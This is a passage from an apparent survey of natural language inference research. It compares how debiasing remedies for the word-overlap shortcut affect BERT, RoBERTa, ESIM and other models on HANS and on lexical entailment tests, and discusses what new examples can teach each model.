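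This raised accuracy on HANS's non-entailments from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Their MultiNLI scores hardly changed, and both still accepted about 99% of HANS's entailments. Adding the right principle to every training prompt instead raised Llama's score to 42.3% and lowered Qwen's to 43.4%. Stating the rule helps somewhat if it changes the training objective, but both models still wrongly accept about half of the non-entailments.

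### Whether mending one failure harms the other

A model that becomes less likely to predict entailment when sentences overlap might start to reject valid lexical entailments, since "The judge paid the violinist" and "The judge paid the musician" share all but one word. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested models on structure and words separately, using HANS for structure and the Glockner set combined with Naik and colleagues' antonyms for words. The table shows BERT's scores with remedies for three different shortcuts.

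| Training | HANS | Lexical test | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| Against word overlap, reweighting | 69.2% | 87.0% | 84.2% |
| Against word overlap, product of experts | 71.0% | 87.8% | 82.8% |
| Against clues in the hypothesis alone, reweighting | 65.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% |
| Against sentence length, reweighting | 56.9% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| The three reweighted models combined | 72.5% | 87.7% | 84.5% |

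(Ordinary BERT scores higher on HANS here than in *UNMASK*, so it is safer to compare remedies within a study than between studies.)

The remedies for word overlap improved both scores. This makes sense because the overlap heuristic causes errors on both tests.

This lexical test can't rule out that correcting for word overlap makes BERT worse at recognizing valid hypernyms, for example that a violinist is a musician. Most of the test's pairs are contradictions, so a model that became less likely to answer "entailment" would score higher even if it had learned nothing about words, and its errors on valid hypernyms would barely affect the total. The results do show that the correction doesn't make BERT worse at recognizing contradictions between words. Measuring its effect on hypernyms would require a test with many hypernym pairs.

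The remedies for overlap lowered BERT's score from 73.9% to about 70% on examples where clues in the wording point to the wrong label, and slightly lowered its average score on four other NLI datasets. The remedy for sentence length reduced accuracy on HANS by seven points, so correcting one shortcut can strengthen a model's reliance on another.

### The same explanations for lexical failures

For the older models, missing information explains lexical failures better than it explains structural ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained ten models on the same MultiNLI data, including these:

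| Model | Lexical test | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| Decomposable Attention | 62.7% | 50.2% |
| ESIM | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| BERT-base | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.6% | 72.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.4% | 80.0% |

The models were trained on the same labelled examples, so the large differences between them on the lexical test must come from the models themselves and their pretraining. KIM's improvement over ESIM on the Glockner set supports this, since access to WordNet was enough to correct many errors. In contrast, ESIM did well on HANS after retraining, without a parser or any other new source of information about grammar.

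Not every kind of pretraining helps. InferSent scored only 38.5% on the lexical test when it used word vectors from ELMo, an earlier pretrained model. InferSent may have lost ELMo's information about the difference between two similar words when it reduced each sentence to a single vector.

Training data also contributes to lexical failures, since a model can do well on SNLI without much of the knowledge in WordNet. It affects lexical and structural ability differently. Liu, Zheng and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base did better on the Glockner lexical test after training on SNLI than on MultiNLI (93.2% against 89.6%), but worse on HANS (67.4% against 72.0%). The Glockner test takes its premises from SNLI, which probably explains part of SNLI's advantage there.

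Structural and lexical failures differ in what new examples can teach the model. About 400 swaps taught BERT to reject swaps with any nouns, and also helped it with relative clauses. ESIM learned which words exclude each other, but largely one pair at a time. If a few examples improve a model's accuracy on word pairs they don't contain, the model must already have known those words. This happened when Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on negated sentences with other nouns.

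Large language models show most clearly that a model can have lexical information without using it. They have learned something about how verbs are related, but word frequency and remembered facts still sway their answers. BERT's reliance on overlap is similar, but it came largely from fine-tuning on MultiNLI, while McKenna and colleagues found attestation bias and frequency bias in models that had only been pretrained. Retraining on a few well-chosen examples may therefore be less effective against these biases, and training on false conclusions, which was meant to reduce one of them, made the other worse.

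Faulty tests are also a greater concern for lexical entailment. Liu, Schwartz and Smith note that their procedure is uninformative for the antonym stress test, because a model could recover completely by learning to answer "contradiction" every time. HANS has equal numbers of entailments and non-entailments, so a model can't do well on it by always giving the same answer. An equally informative lexical experiment would train the model on hypernym pairs in both orders for some words and test it on other words. A large improvement on the other words would mean that the model already knew them but hadn't been using that knowledge. If it improved only on the words it was trained on, it probably never knew the others.
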